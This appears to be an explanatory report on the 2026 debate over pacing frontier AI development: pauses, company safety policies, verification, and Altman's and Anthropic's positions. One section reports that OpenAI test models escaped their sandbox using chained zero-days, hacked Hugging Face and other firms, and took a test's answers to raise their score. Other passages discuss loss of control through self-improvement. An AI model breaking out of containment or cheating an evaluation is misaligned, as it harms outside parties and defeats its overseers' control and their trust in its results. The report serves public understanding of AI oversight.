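# Voluntary and government-led slowdown of AI development: the debate of July 2026

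## What slowing AI development means and who could do it

Slowing AI development, which many people in the field now call pacing, means deliberately controlling how fast companies build the most advanced AI, and it can mean going slower without stopping. Two calls for it appeared on 28 July 2026. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". The news agency AFP took him to mean that developers might have to slow down voluntarily (*AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*, The Standard). In a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down. The two calls raise the question of whether companies or the state should set the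 pace of AI development.

### What people want to slow, and why

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Pacing proposals concern only these models and the handful of companies that build them. The particular worry in 2026 is automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing, training and testing new ones. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, divides that work into two skills, software engineering and "research taste" (judgment about which experiments are worth running).

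Companies have automated much more of the engineering than of the judgment. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that by May its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase. To test Claude's judgment, Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, acted as judge. It preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time in April, up from 51% the previous November. These figures overstate the models' judgment, since Anthropic had picked moments where the human choice had room for improvement. On 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

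Recursive self-improvement is a cycle in which each generation of AI helps build a more capable next one. People use the term for different degrees of this, which causes some confusion. In June Anthropic reserved it for a system that could design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote "we are not there yet". Three months later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the term more loosely in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), to mean AI's growing part in building the next AI. He wrote that this was already starting across the industry and had drastically sped up progress since about the summer.

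People who expect the full version want the option to slow down mainly because checking takes time. Human review of code had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic by June. If models with slightly wrong aims build their successors, the flaws could become more frequent and harder to understand with each generation, until people lose control of the systems. Anthropic considers this possible, but says the models could also become good enough at research to solve the problem themselves. IFP adds a danger from outside the companies. Jumps in hacking or biological ability, which now come occasionally, could come every week or every day, too fast for anyone to prepare defenses. IFP found empirical support for rapid automation but thought the case for the risks rested more on qualitative argument.

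The worry became more concrete in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Amodei fears a similar group of AI agents with the same disposition and greater abilities. He thinks an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk, because they show how training goes wrong. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he argues, models were too weak to teach researchers much, and studying them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

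### Training, internal use and release

A company can slow the training of new models, its own use of models for research, or the release of models to the public. A rule about one of these may not affect the others. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in the two months before the petition, the Trump administration used export controls, which led Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of another. Those measures governed who could use finished models but did not by themselves slow the research behind the next ones.

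For anyone worried about recursive self-improvement, internal use matters most, because the cycle runs inside the company before the public sees anything. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which the forecasting group published in the week after the petition, lists four ways for a government to reach it:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, internal ones included, for example by making companies spend all their compute (chips and data-center capacity) on serving customers;
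- minimum shares of compute for customers and for published safety research, for example 70% and 25%, which would leave about 5% for making models more capable;
- a rule that companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least, say, nine months earlier;
- a ceiling on risk, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors.

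Under the nine-month rule, the public would probably get each model before its developer could use it for research. IFP argues that companies can move compute from risky internal research to customers and new applications, so people outside the companies might not notice a slowdown.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines what an inspector would need to enforce each of these rules, and the requirements differ considerably. To enforce the nine-month rule, the inspector must know which model the researchers are using. Minimum shares require a way of classifying compute, and a risk ceiling requires an estimate of the danger itself, which can't be measured directly.

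### A pause, a slower pace and a ban

A pause stops specified work for a time. Anthropic points out that for a pause to be credible, it must be settled in advance what triggers it, what ends it and who judges whether those conditions are met. A pause also needs a limit that developers may not exceed. *AI breakout time*, an essay from September 2026, distinguishes freezing every company at its current level, which preserves the leader's advantage, from letting the others catch up.

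A ban forbids a kind of system and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to lift it. The clearest example is an October 2025 open letter, whose text appears in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Its signers called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and strong public support for building it.

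With a slower pace, work continues but new capabilities arrive later. The AI Futures Project defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level appear in a given jurisdiction, which is broad enough to include a temporary pause. Amodei defines it more narrowly. He wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". This is in tension with the June position of his company, Anthropic, which wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause and expected to join one if its rivals verifiably did the same.

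IFP has some reason to call the word "pacing" vague. Its own version is to identify the research activities that could cause severe harm, set thresholds, and shift resources away from those activities if a company crosses one. AI could improve much faster than it does today and still count as paced in this sense. So two people who endorse pacing may disagree about whether anything should slow down.

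Slower development is not always safer. Gan distinguishes two dangers. The first comes from having a model of a given ability in the world, and it builds up each month. The second comes from the step to a stronger model, and it depends on how far developers advance, not how fast. Spreading the same advance over more months therefore adds to the first danger and leaves the second unchanged. The extra time helps only if safety researchers use it to reduce both, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how productive their research is.

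### Four routes

In a voluntary slowdown, companies choose to slow AI development, alone or by agreement, without a legal duty to do so. In a government-mandated slowdown, a law, order or treaty requires them to slow it. Each kind takes two forms.

| Route | Who decides | Whom it binds | What happens to a company that ignores it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One company acts alone | Its own leadership | That company, for as long as it chooses | Nothing beyond lost trust; it can change its mind |
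| Companies agree among themselves | The companies that join | Those companies | The others may resume work, or sue if they have a contract |
| A government requires it | That country's lawmakers or executive | Companies within its jurisdiction | Penalties under the law or order |
| Governments agree with each other | The governments that sign | States directly, and companies through national law | Penalties at home; if its government looks away, other states may restart their own programs |

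A company can slow its own AI development without anyone's permission. Anthropic concedes that a pause by one developer is possible immediately but "accomplishes much less", because it mostly changes which developer is ahead. It may also be unclear who within a company could order a pause. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that every developer should name the person who can stop a training run or a deployment, rather than only recommend stopping it. The paper notes that outside evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop anything.

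*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) sets out a design for an agreement among companies. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain work, other developers learn of the failure and pause related work, and everyone resumes only after meeting safety thresholds. The obstacle is antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wants a US antitrust waiver, and that companies in Europe have nobody to ask for one. An agreement among companies may therefore need at least a government's permission.

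A government can require a slowdown from companies that would never volunteer for one. The AI Futures Project thinks that the United States could already require pacing with little setup time, although preparation would make it cheaper and more effective. The government would send in auditors with extensive access to the companies. The standard worry is regulatory capture, in which the regulated companies shape the rules to serve their own interests. Altman said that any slowdown must not feel like regulatory capture or collusion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself and notes that Amodei, who proposes the rules, runs the company currently winning the race. The AI Futures Project warns of the opposite danger, that a hostile government could use subjective risk assessments against a company it dislikes. This is harder to do with a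 compute limit that applies equally to all companies.

Agreements between governments depend on verification, which means checking from outside that a company or country is keeping to an agreed limit. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime in which states forbid training above a set amount of compute but let people keep using existing models. Governments would gather large clusters of AI chips in monitored data centers, use hardware to detect forbidden training, and track new chips from production onward. Limits on research need further checks, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms. Anthropic considers verification harder for AI than for nuclear arms control, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that the task gets harder over time, because compute keeps growing even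 while everyone obeys a pause, so a secret program needs less and less time to match the most capable models from before the pause.

Most proposals combine routes. Amodei's plan starts with one company committing to admit outside evaluators, moves to coordination among companies in democracies with government help, and ends with an attempt at global agreement. The AI Futures Project would begin with US regulation and extend it abroad. The two calls of 28 July are also compatible. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to pacing work led by the US government, in a statement quoted in ABC7 San Francisco's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

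### The competition problem

Suppose that every leading company would rather the whole industry slowed down than raced. Each still has a reason to keep going. If its rivals slow down, it can take the lead by continuing. If its rivals continue, it loses customers and its place at the frontier by slowing down, and the technology arrives nearly as soon anyway. So they all continue, even though they would all prefer a slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls this a prisoner's dilemma, after the standard example in game theory. Financial commitments add to the pressure to continue. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, commitments that make sense only if growth continues.

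The same reasoning applies to countries, so a law in one of them may not be enough. American companies and officials fear that slowing alone would give the lead to China, whose developers of open-weight models are closing the gap. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, so no company or government can recall the model after its release. The AI Futures Project replies that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker US models to learn from and less to steal. But this effect is limited, and *Agreements Have a Clock* warns that domestic rules can raise global risk if they concentrate the delay late in development, when a follower can catch up at a high level of capability.

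### "Slow down now" and "build the means to slow down later"

These are different requests, and much of the news coverage merged them. The wire story that ABC7 San Francisco carried opens by saying that staff urged the US government to slow AI development, but its next sentence gives the actual request, which was for support in developing tools. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* adds that the signers wanted tighter regulation of the industry. AFP wrote about slowing the release of models, but the employees' request was about the pace of automated AI development.

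The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* is more exact: the petition does not call for a stop or a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of the signers and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Some do want a slowdown. OpenAI researcher Leo Gao wrote in a personal comment beside the petition that "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

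A company that slows down now gives up revenue or some of its lead. Merely endorsing tools for a later slowdown requires very little sacrifice, because the company can keep training at full speed. It may do so in good faith, since nobody can yet verify that its rivals have stopped.

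## Calls to slow down before July 2026

In 2023 most people asking for a slowdown were critics outside the leading AI companies, and no company did what they asked. By June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were also writing that the world should be able to slow AI development. Over the same three years, though, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own, and Altman went from supporting government licenses to opposing required approvals.

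### The six-month pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, the month OpenAI released its model GPT-4. More than 31,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The signers called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not quickly arrange a voluntary pause, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

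The labs and outside experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, with independent auditors to check that developers followed them. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research and the use of systems already on the market could continue. But the letter contains no method for verifying a pause, or for judging before training whether a new model would be more powerful than GPT-4.

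The signers also quoted OpenAI's statement that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power, and wrote that "that point is now."

At an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 13 April, Altman said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). According to Business Insider, he agreed with parts of its argument and pointed out that OpenAI had spent more than six months working on GPT-4 between the end of training and its release. The signers, however, wanted a delay in training rather than in release.

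OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4. Altman told the Senate in May that the company had no plans to start on GPT-5 within six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). OpenAI therefore expected to do roughly what the signers wanted with its largest model, but for its own reasons and without promising to. Google was meanwhile building its Gemini model. No coordinated pause followed, and no government imposed a moratorium.

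### Altman's proposal for licenses

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, and Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would make. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Altman first proposed a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licenses. He also proposed that models pass tests for dangerous capabilities, such as copying themselves and escaping onto the internet, before developers could deploy them. Independent experts would audit the results.

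Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that licenses would be for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, rather than for the models of the time. When Senator Lindsey Graham brought up China, Altman said the controls needed to have "global effect", though a world organization was only one way to achieve this. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, doubted that a new agency was necessary and preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

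An agency that can refuse or withdraw a license can stop a company whether or not its rivals stop too, though Altman did not present licensing as a way to slow AI down. His emphasis had changed two years later, in May 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported that he told senators that to keep winning would take "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

### Promises to pause under stated conditions

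Meanwhile, the companies wrote safety policies that included conditional pauses. Under such a policy, a company specifies in advance a dangerous capability and the safeguards it would require. If the capability arrives before the safeguards are ready, the company pauses. This approach avoids the letter's arbitrary six months and doesn't require an agreement with anyone.

Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, explains that the policy set required safeguards for each level of capability, and that Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if capabilities advanced faster than safety work.

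OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds in each area, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches "High" needs strong safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it specifies adequate safeguards.

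For self-improvement, OpenAI would consider the Critical level reached if an AI agent outperformed human research scientists, or if the company's progress sped up enough for several months. The second threshold is a full model generation of progress, such as the step from its model o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (four weeks, for example). At that rate, OpenAI would go through about three generations in three months, so if it missed the earlier sign, the halt would come very late.

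OpenAI itself judges whether a model has reached the threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but it must announce this publicly, conclude that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI also expected to revise the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

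Anthropic rewrote its policy before it ever had to pause. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (24 February 2026) no longer commits the company to stopping alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow development without regulation.

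The new policy still contains two situations in which Anthropic would delay development. Both involve what it calls a highly capable model, one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into a single year:

- Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It would then delay until it had a strong argument that it had contained catastrophic risk, but only for as long as it believed it had a significant lead.
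- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument. It would then delay until its own precautions were at least as good.

Neither situation covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, the case people worry about most. Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, but this does not commit it to pausing.

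The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether Anthropic's precautions are adequate. If their case for continuing relies heavily on the risks that other developers create anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must also approve it. For highly capable models, if Anthropic withholds important parts of its risk report from the public, outside reviewers must publish an assessment, which can embarrass the company but gives them no power to stop it.

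Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old policy's threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". When the evidence is this ambiguous, it matters a great deal who judges it, and here the judge was the company that would have to face the consequences of a positive finding. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties eventually decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough across the industry.

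### Anthropic asks for a way to pause

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Axios called Anthropic the first frontier lab to ask explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism.

Its best-known figure is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code Anthropic merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Anthropic's best model let them produce about four times as much as they would with no AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

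Two experiments are more informative about research itself. In one, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster. In the other, AI agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between what the weak supervisor could do alone and what the strong model could do when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, in 800 cumulative hours and with about $18,000 of compute. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. The two experiments are good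 evidence that AI had sped up well-specified research, but much weaker evidence that it could run a research program without people.

Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures. Progress could stall, which they consider unlikely. AI could do most of the work while humans set the direction, which they think the evidence supports. Or AI could build its own successors. They want an option to slow or pause AI development because the two faster futures would leave society and safety research little time to catch up.

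They write that a meaningful pause would require well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions. Each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped, so that nobody could use the pause to jump ahead in secret. They point to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, as proof that countries can verify limits on a dangerous technology. But they add that such arrangements took decades to build and "we don't have that long". Anthropic promised to research verification and to bring policymakers, researchers, civil society and other companies together. It expected to slow down if the others verifiably did.

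The 2023 signers had also wanted all the important developers to stop in a way that others could verify. They had named a date, a limit and a government fallback. Anthropic named none of these and did not say who would run the mechanism. It added an explanation of why verification is so hard, and a conditional promise from a company that would itself have to stop.

Several reports overstated the request. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic was "urging an industrywide pause". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* said that Anthropic favored "unilaterally tapping the brakes", which is nearly the opposite of its position. Anthropic had written that an effective slowdown would probably be good, but that one that let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

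Others doubted Anthropic's motive. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had reportedly filed confidentially to go public days earlier, at a valuation near $1 trillion. Mark Riedl, a Georgia Tech computer scientist quoted in Scientific American, complained that the big companies were all joining a "hype train" about self-improvement. Clark said in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) that the company wanted to "give people a sense of what's coming".

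The timing is a fair reason to be suspicious, and Anthropic's conditional promise didn't require it to give up anything in the meantime. But the timing doesn't show that the data are wrong. It also isn't obvious that a company about to sell shares gains by telling investors it might stop developing its main product.

### OpenAI asks for an international body

In April, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that OpenAI expected periods when it would have to work with governments, international agencies and other developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". He did not say what would start such a period or who could end it.

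OpenAI's plan of 8 June was more definite about the institution. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), which the press calls "Built to benefit everyone", Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organization to coordinate the leading AI projects. One of its goals should be to let the world take coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety research and society could keep pace. They argued that this was needed because commercial and national rivalry creates incentives that are "hard to escape". They did not say which countries would join, what powers the organization would have over companies, or when it should be set up.

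The same plan puts an automated AI researcher first among OpenAI's current goals. Altman and Pachocki thought that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research alongside its staff. They argued that people would need this help to make enough progress on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The argument is serious, but OpenAI has a target date for the technology and none for the institution that could slow it. If the automated researcher arrives before that institution, companies will have to manage the acceleration with whatever they have by then. Like Anthropic, OpenAI was preparing to sell shares, and it filed its own confidential papers on the day it published the plan, according to TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'*.

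### Altman's advice to Congress

In the week before OpenAI published this plan, Altman was in Washington arguing against mandatory federal approval of new models, which Congress could have adopted much sooner. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing people familiar with his message, reports that he urged lawmakers to reject proposals to require this approval before a model's release. He asked them instead to give the Commerce Department more money for testing and to add scientists who understood hacking, biological weapons and national security. President Trump had just signed an order asking companies to submit models for testing voluntarily. Under Altman's approach, the government would learn more about new models but gain no power to block them.

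This did not strictly contradict the plan of 8 June, since someone could oppose a national rule about releases and still want an international way to slow the research. But his advice is hard to reconcile with his 2023 testimony, in which he wanted a licensing agency and tests that a model must pass before deployment. China was already a competitor then, and he had responded to that concern by asking for controls with global effect while still supporting licenses at home.

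Before July 2026, Altman accepted that the world might need to slow frontier AI, and he wanted governments to be able to do it together. He opposed letting the US government alone hold up a release. This position placed few constraints on OpenAI in the near term, because the approval requirement he opposed could have passed Congress within months, while the international organization he supported did not yet exist.

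## What Sam Altman proposed in July 2026

On 28 July Altman said that "we" might have to pace AI development, but he did not say who should be in charge of the pacing. AFP wrote that he thought developers might have to slow down voluntarily, while Semafor wrote a day later that he supported legislation to slow them down. His actions and statements in Washington that week fit a role for government better than a voluntary slowdown, though he didn't commit to any particular law.

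### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an outside party had gained unauthorized access to its production infrastructure, according to a letter to OpenAI from the Office of Rep. Casar. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the intruder was its own AI. Axios reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and the New York AI infrastructure firm Modal Labs.

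The models broke into Hugging Face to get a better score while OpenAI was testing how good they were at hacking. Altman described the break-in in a podcast interview, according to *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a Chinese account by 龙. He said an unreleased model combined several zero-days (security flaws unknown to the software's makers) to get out of its sandbox, a closed test environment. It then got into several of Hugging Face's systems and took the answers to the test.

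During the attack, Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with an American AI model, but the model's guardrails against hacking made it useless for the purpose, so the company turned to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, as Fortune (2026) reported.

OpenAI called the breach "an unprecedented incident" and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers, but gave no date. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, asked for a detailed transcript, as Fortune (2026) reported. He wanted to know whether the top-level agent had known about the hacking, or whether its subagents had drifted from its values.

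The breach isn't obviously an argument for slowing down. The hosts of TechCrunch's podcast *Equity* blamed sloppy security about as much as the model. *Sam Altman 突然改口“AI要减速”！* (李, 2026) reproduces part of their conversation. Anthony Ha said that the model should never have been able to reach the internet, and that the trouble began when OpenAI failed to secure the test site. Sean O'Kane added that some security researchers saw nothing new in the techniques. He compared the model to the Watergate burglars because it had been noisy and had made little effort to cover its tracks. If they are right, the remedy is a better sandbox, which OpenAI could build without anybody slowing down. Ha conceded, though, that such human mistakes become much more dangerous as models become more capable.

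### What Altman said on the podcast

The interview came out on 28 July on *Invest Like the Best*, the investor Patrick O'Shaughnessy's podcast. It ran for more than fifty minutes, and according to the show notes, the segment on Hugging Face took about three of them. Altman called the breach "an extremely sci-fi cyber incident", as quoted by Forkast, and said it was the first security incident he had "felt very viscerally". He was a little surprised that more people hadn't reacted as he had. According to 龙, he was speaking only days after the breach, so he probably recorded the interview before the petition appeared.

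Altman described a short-term response and a possible longer-term one. In the short term, OpenAI had paused work on the model while it improved its sandboxes. Most reports say it paused training, while AFP says it paused testing. OpenAI now had to assume that a model could string together several unknown flaws, and it had to work out what would still count as a secure test environment.

According to 龙, Altman said that if AI capabilities kept advancing at this sort of rate, it might be necessary to pace development to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels". In computer security, hardening a system means making it more difficult to attack. He seems to have meant that companies like Hugging Face would need time to fix their software and prepare their defenses before the next jump in ability, though "society" suggests something broader than software.

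Altman's reason differs from that of the petition, whose signers feared that AI capabilities could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. His reason concerns the world outside the labs, and by itself it might justify only a delay in releasing models. But the model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, so a rule about releases would not have protected the company. Anyone who takes the breach as the reason for pacing should therefore also want limits on what companies train and test internally. Altman's phrase "the rate of AI development" is broad enough to include such limits, but he didn't mention them explicitly.

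In the same interview, Altman said that the next twelve months might be OpenAI's best and that its progress would be even more striking than before, so he was not announcing a slowdown at the company. He thought artificial general intelligence was very close. He also said that OpenAI, once called reckless for buying so much computing power, had bought too little. The show notes mention a plan to build a gigawatt of new capacity every week.

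O'Kane noted that Altman was careful to speak of pacing rather than a pause. He expected the caution to last until it conflicted with the company's incentives. His co-host Kirsten Korosec wondered how OpenAI could control its pace while increasing its revenue, raising money and preparing to sell shares. Altman did not address this in his quoted remarks. He described pacing as something that might become necessary, but did not specify the level of capability at which it would begin.

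### The two conditions

Altman said that any such effort would have to proceed "in a way that does not feel like regulatory capture for anyone" or like "collusion among the frontier labs". He added that getting this right would take some work.

The first condition is about who writes the rules. Suppose the largest developers helped draft a law that let only companies with a costly safety program train frontier models, and no start-up could afford one. The law might slow AI development but mainly protect the companies that helped draft it. The condition therefore excludes some government-mandated slowdowns, even ones that a legislature passes in the normal way. It would also exclude a licensing agency like the one Altman proposed in 2023 if the leading companies set its standards.

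Altman's comments on distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, are some evidence that he wasn't looking for protection from competitors. When O'Shaughnessy asked about it, Altman said he would rather people didn't do it, but that it wasn't among his ten biggest worries, because OpenAI could pay for training out of what it earned by serving customers. Amodei had called for tighter controls on distillation the day before the interview came out, and a chief executive who wanted rules against his rivals would have had good reason to do the same.

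The second condition rules out a private agreement among the leading labs. If they agreed to hold back their best models, outsiders would find it hard to tell this from a cartel restricting supply, and antitrust law might treat it as one. A single company could still slow down by itself, but this would achieve little.

So the labs must not write the rules to suit themselves or settle the pace among themselves. Both conditions are met most easily if a public authority decides how fast companies may go, after hearing from the companies and others. An agreement among companies might also meet them if a government approved and supervised it. Altman did not draw either conclusion on the podcast.

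His wording also makes the conditions difficult to apply. He spoke of what pacing would feel like, and almost any effective limit would feel like capture to some company that loses from it. Taken literally, "for anyone" would let a single aggrieved developer block the idea, so he presumably meant something looser, such as a process that most outsiders would accept as fair.

### Where "voluntary" came from

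The word "voluntarily" comes from AFP, which wrote in a report carried by The Standard that developers "might need to voluntarily pump the brakes". This was AFP's paraphrase, as was its later statement that the industry might have to agree to a slowdown. The direct quotations contain the remark about pacing, the two conditions and the comment that this would take work, but no mechanism for a slowdown.

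The "we" in Altman's sentence could mean OpenAI, the AI industry or society as a whole. AFP seems to have taken it to mean the industry, a natural reading when the head of an AI company is speaking. But an agreement within the industry could feel like collusion, so the paraphrase fits poorly with the condition AFP quoted immediately after it.

AFP may also have been using "voluntary" loosely. In the same report, it wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had "voluntarily complied" when the US government blocked the release of their models earlier in the year, though few people would call a slowdown voluntary if a government had ordered it.

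The word mattered because of its place in AFP's report, which began with employees asking the US government to help, then turned to Altman, who hadn't signed their petition and who supposedly thought developers might slow down voluntarily. This made the employees and Altman appear to propose rival mechanisms. The notes for TechCrunch's *Equity* episode give a similar impression, that it may be time for the industry to "pace" itself, though "pace" is Altman's word and "itself" is not. The effect on the coverage was uneven. Forkast and 龙 both reported the remark about pacing without adding a mechanism, and Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* (2026) put Altman's company on the side of the petition and contrasted it with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

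The most specific claim that OpenAI preferred an industry-led approach is in *Сем Альтман прагне уповільнити темпи розвитку штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that appears to translate a TechCrunch story. Сизов wrote that OpenAI rejected attempts to write government rules for AI models and supposedly wanted the labs to set up nominally independent organizations to evaluate the models and their makers' approach to safety. The article contains no quotation from Altman or OpenAI to support this.

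The claim is partly right, since OpenAI did oppose mandatory approval of new models, but the rest is hard to match with what the company was asking for. In June it wanted Congress to expand the Commerce Department's testing program, which already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). The proposal closest to the arrangement Сизов described came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. On 14 July he suggested a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee, as Axios' *AI's manifesto war* recounts. Even if OpenAI did favor evaluators set up by the labs, that would settle only who tests the models. Somebody would still have to decide how a bad result should affect the pace of development.

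### Altman in Washington

The day after the podcast, Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had talked with White House officials about "the need to pace it as the models get more capable", and that he thought this was in everyone's interest. These remarks are the best evidence of his view from that week because they are his own words, spoken in public. He had said on the podcast that pacing "may" be necessary, but now he called it a need. He still didn't say whether the government should order a slowdown, permit one or only prepare for one.

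On the trip, Altman talked to the administration mostly about Astra, OpenAI's next family of models, rather than pacing, according to Axios. He also met Senators Bernie Moreno, Jon Husted and Raphael Warnock, and said that they had discussed the breach "a little bit" (The American Bazaar's *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (2026)). *7/29*, from the newsletter MTS, gives a longer list of people he met, including Senator Ted Cruz, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, though CNBC reported the same day that he had yet to meet Wiles. The newsletter also reports that Altman endorsed pacing in these meetings, but gives no source.

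Reports differ on what kind of AI legislation Altman supported. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reports that he supported "legislation to slow AI development". PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports only that he supported federal AI legislation and was "certainly" in favor of guardrails for cybersecurity, but hadn't discussed specific proposals. A cybersecurity guardrail, such as a law requiring companies to secure their test environments, needn't slow development. Semafor may have merged his support for legislation with his support for pacing. Without a quotation from Altman, its report is weak evidence that he supported a legislated slowdown.

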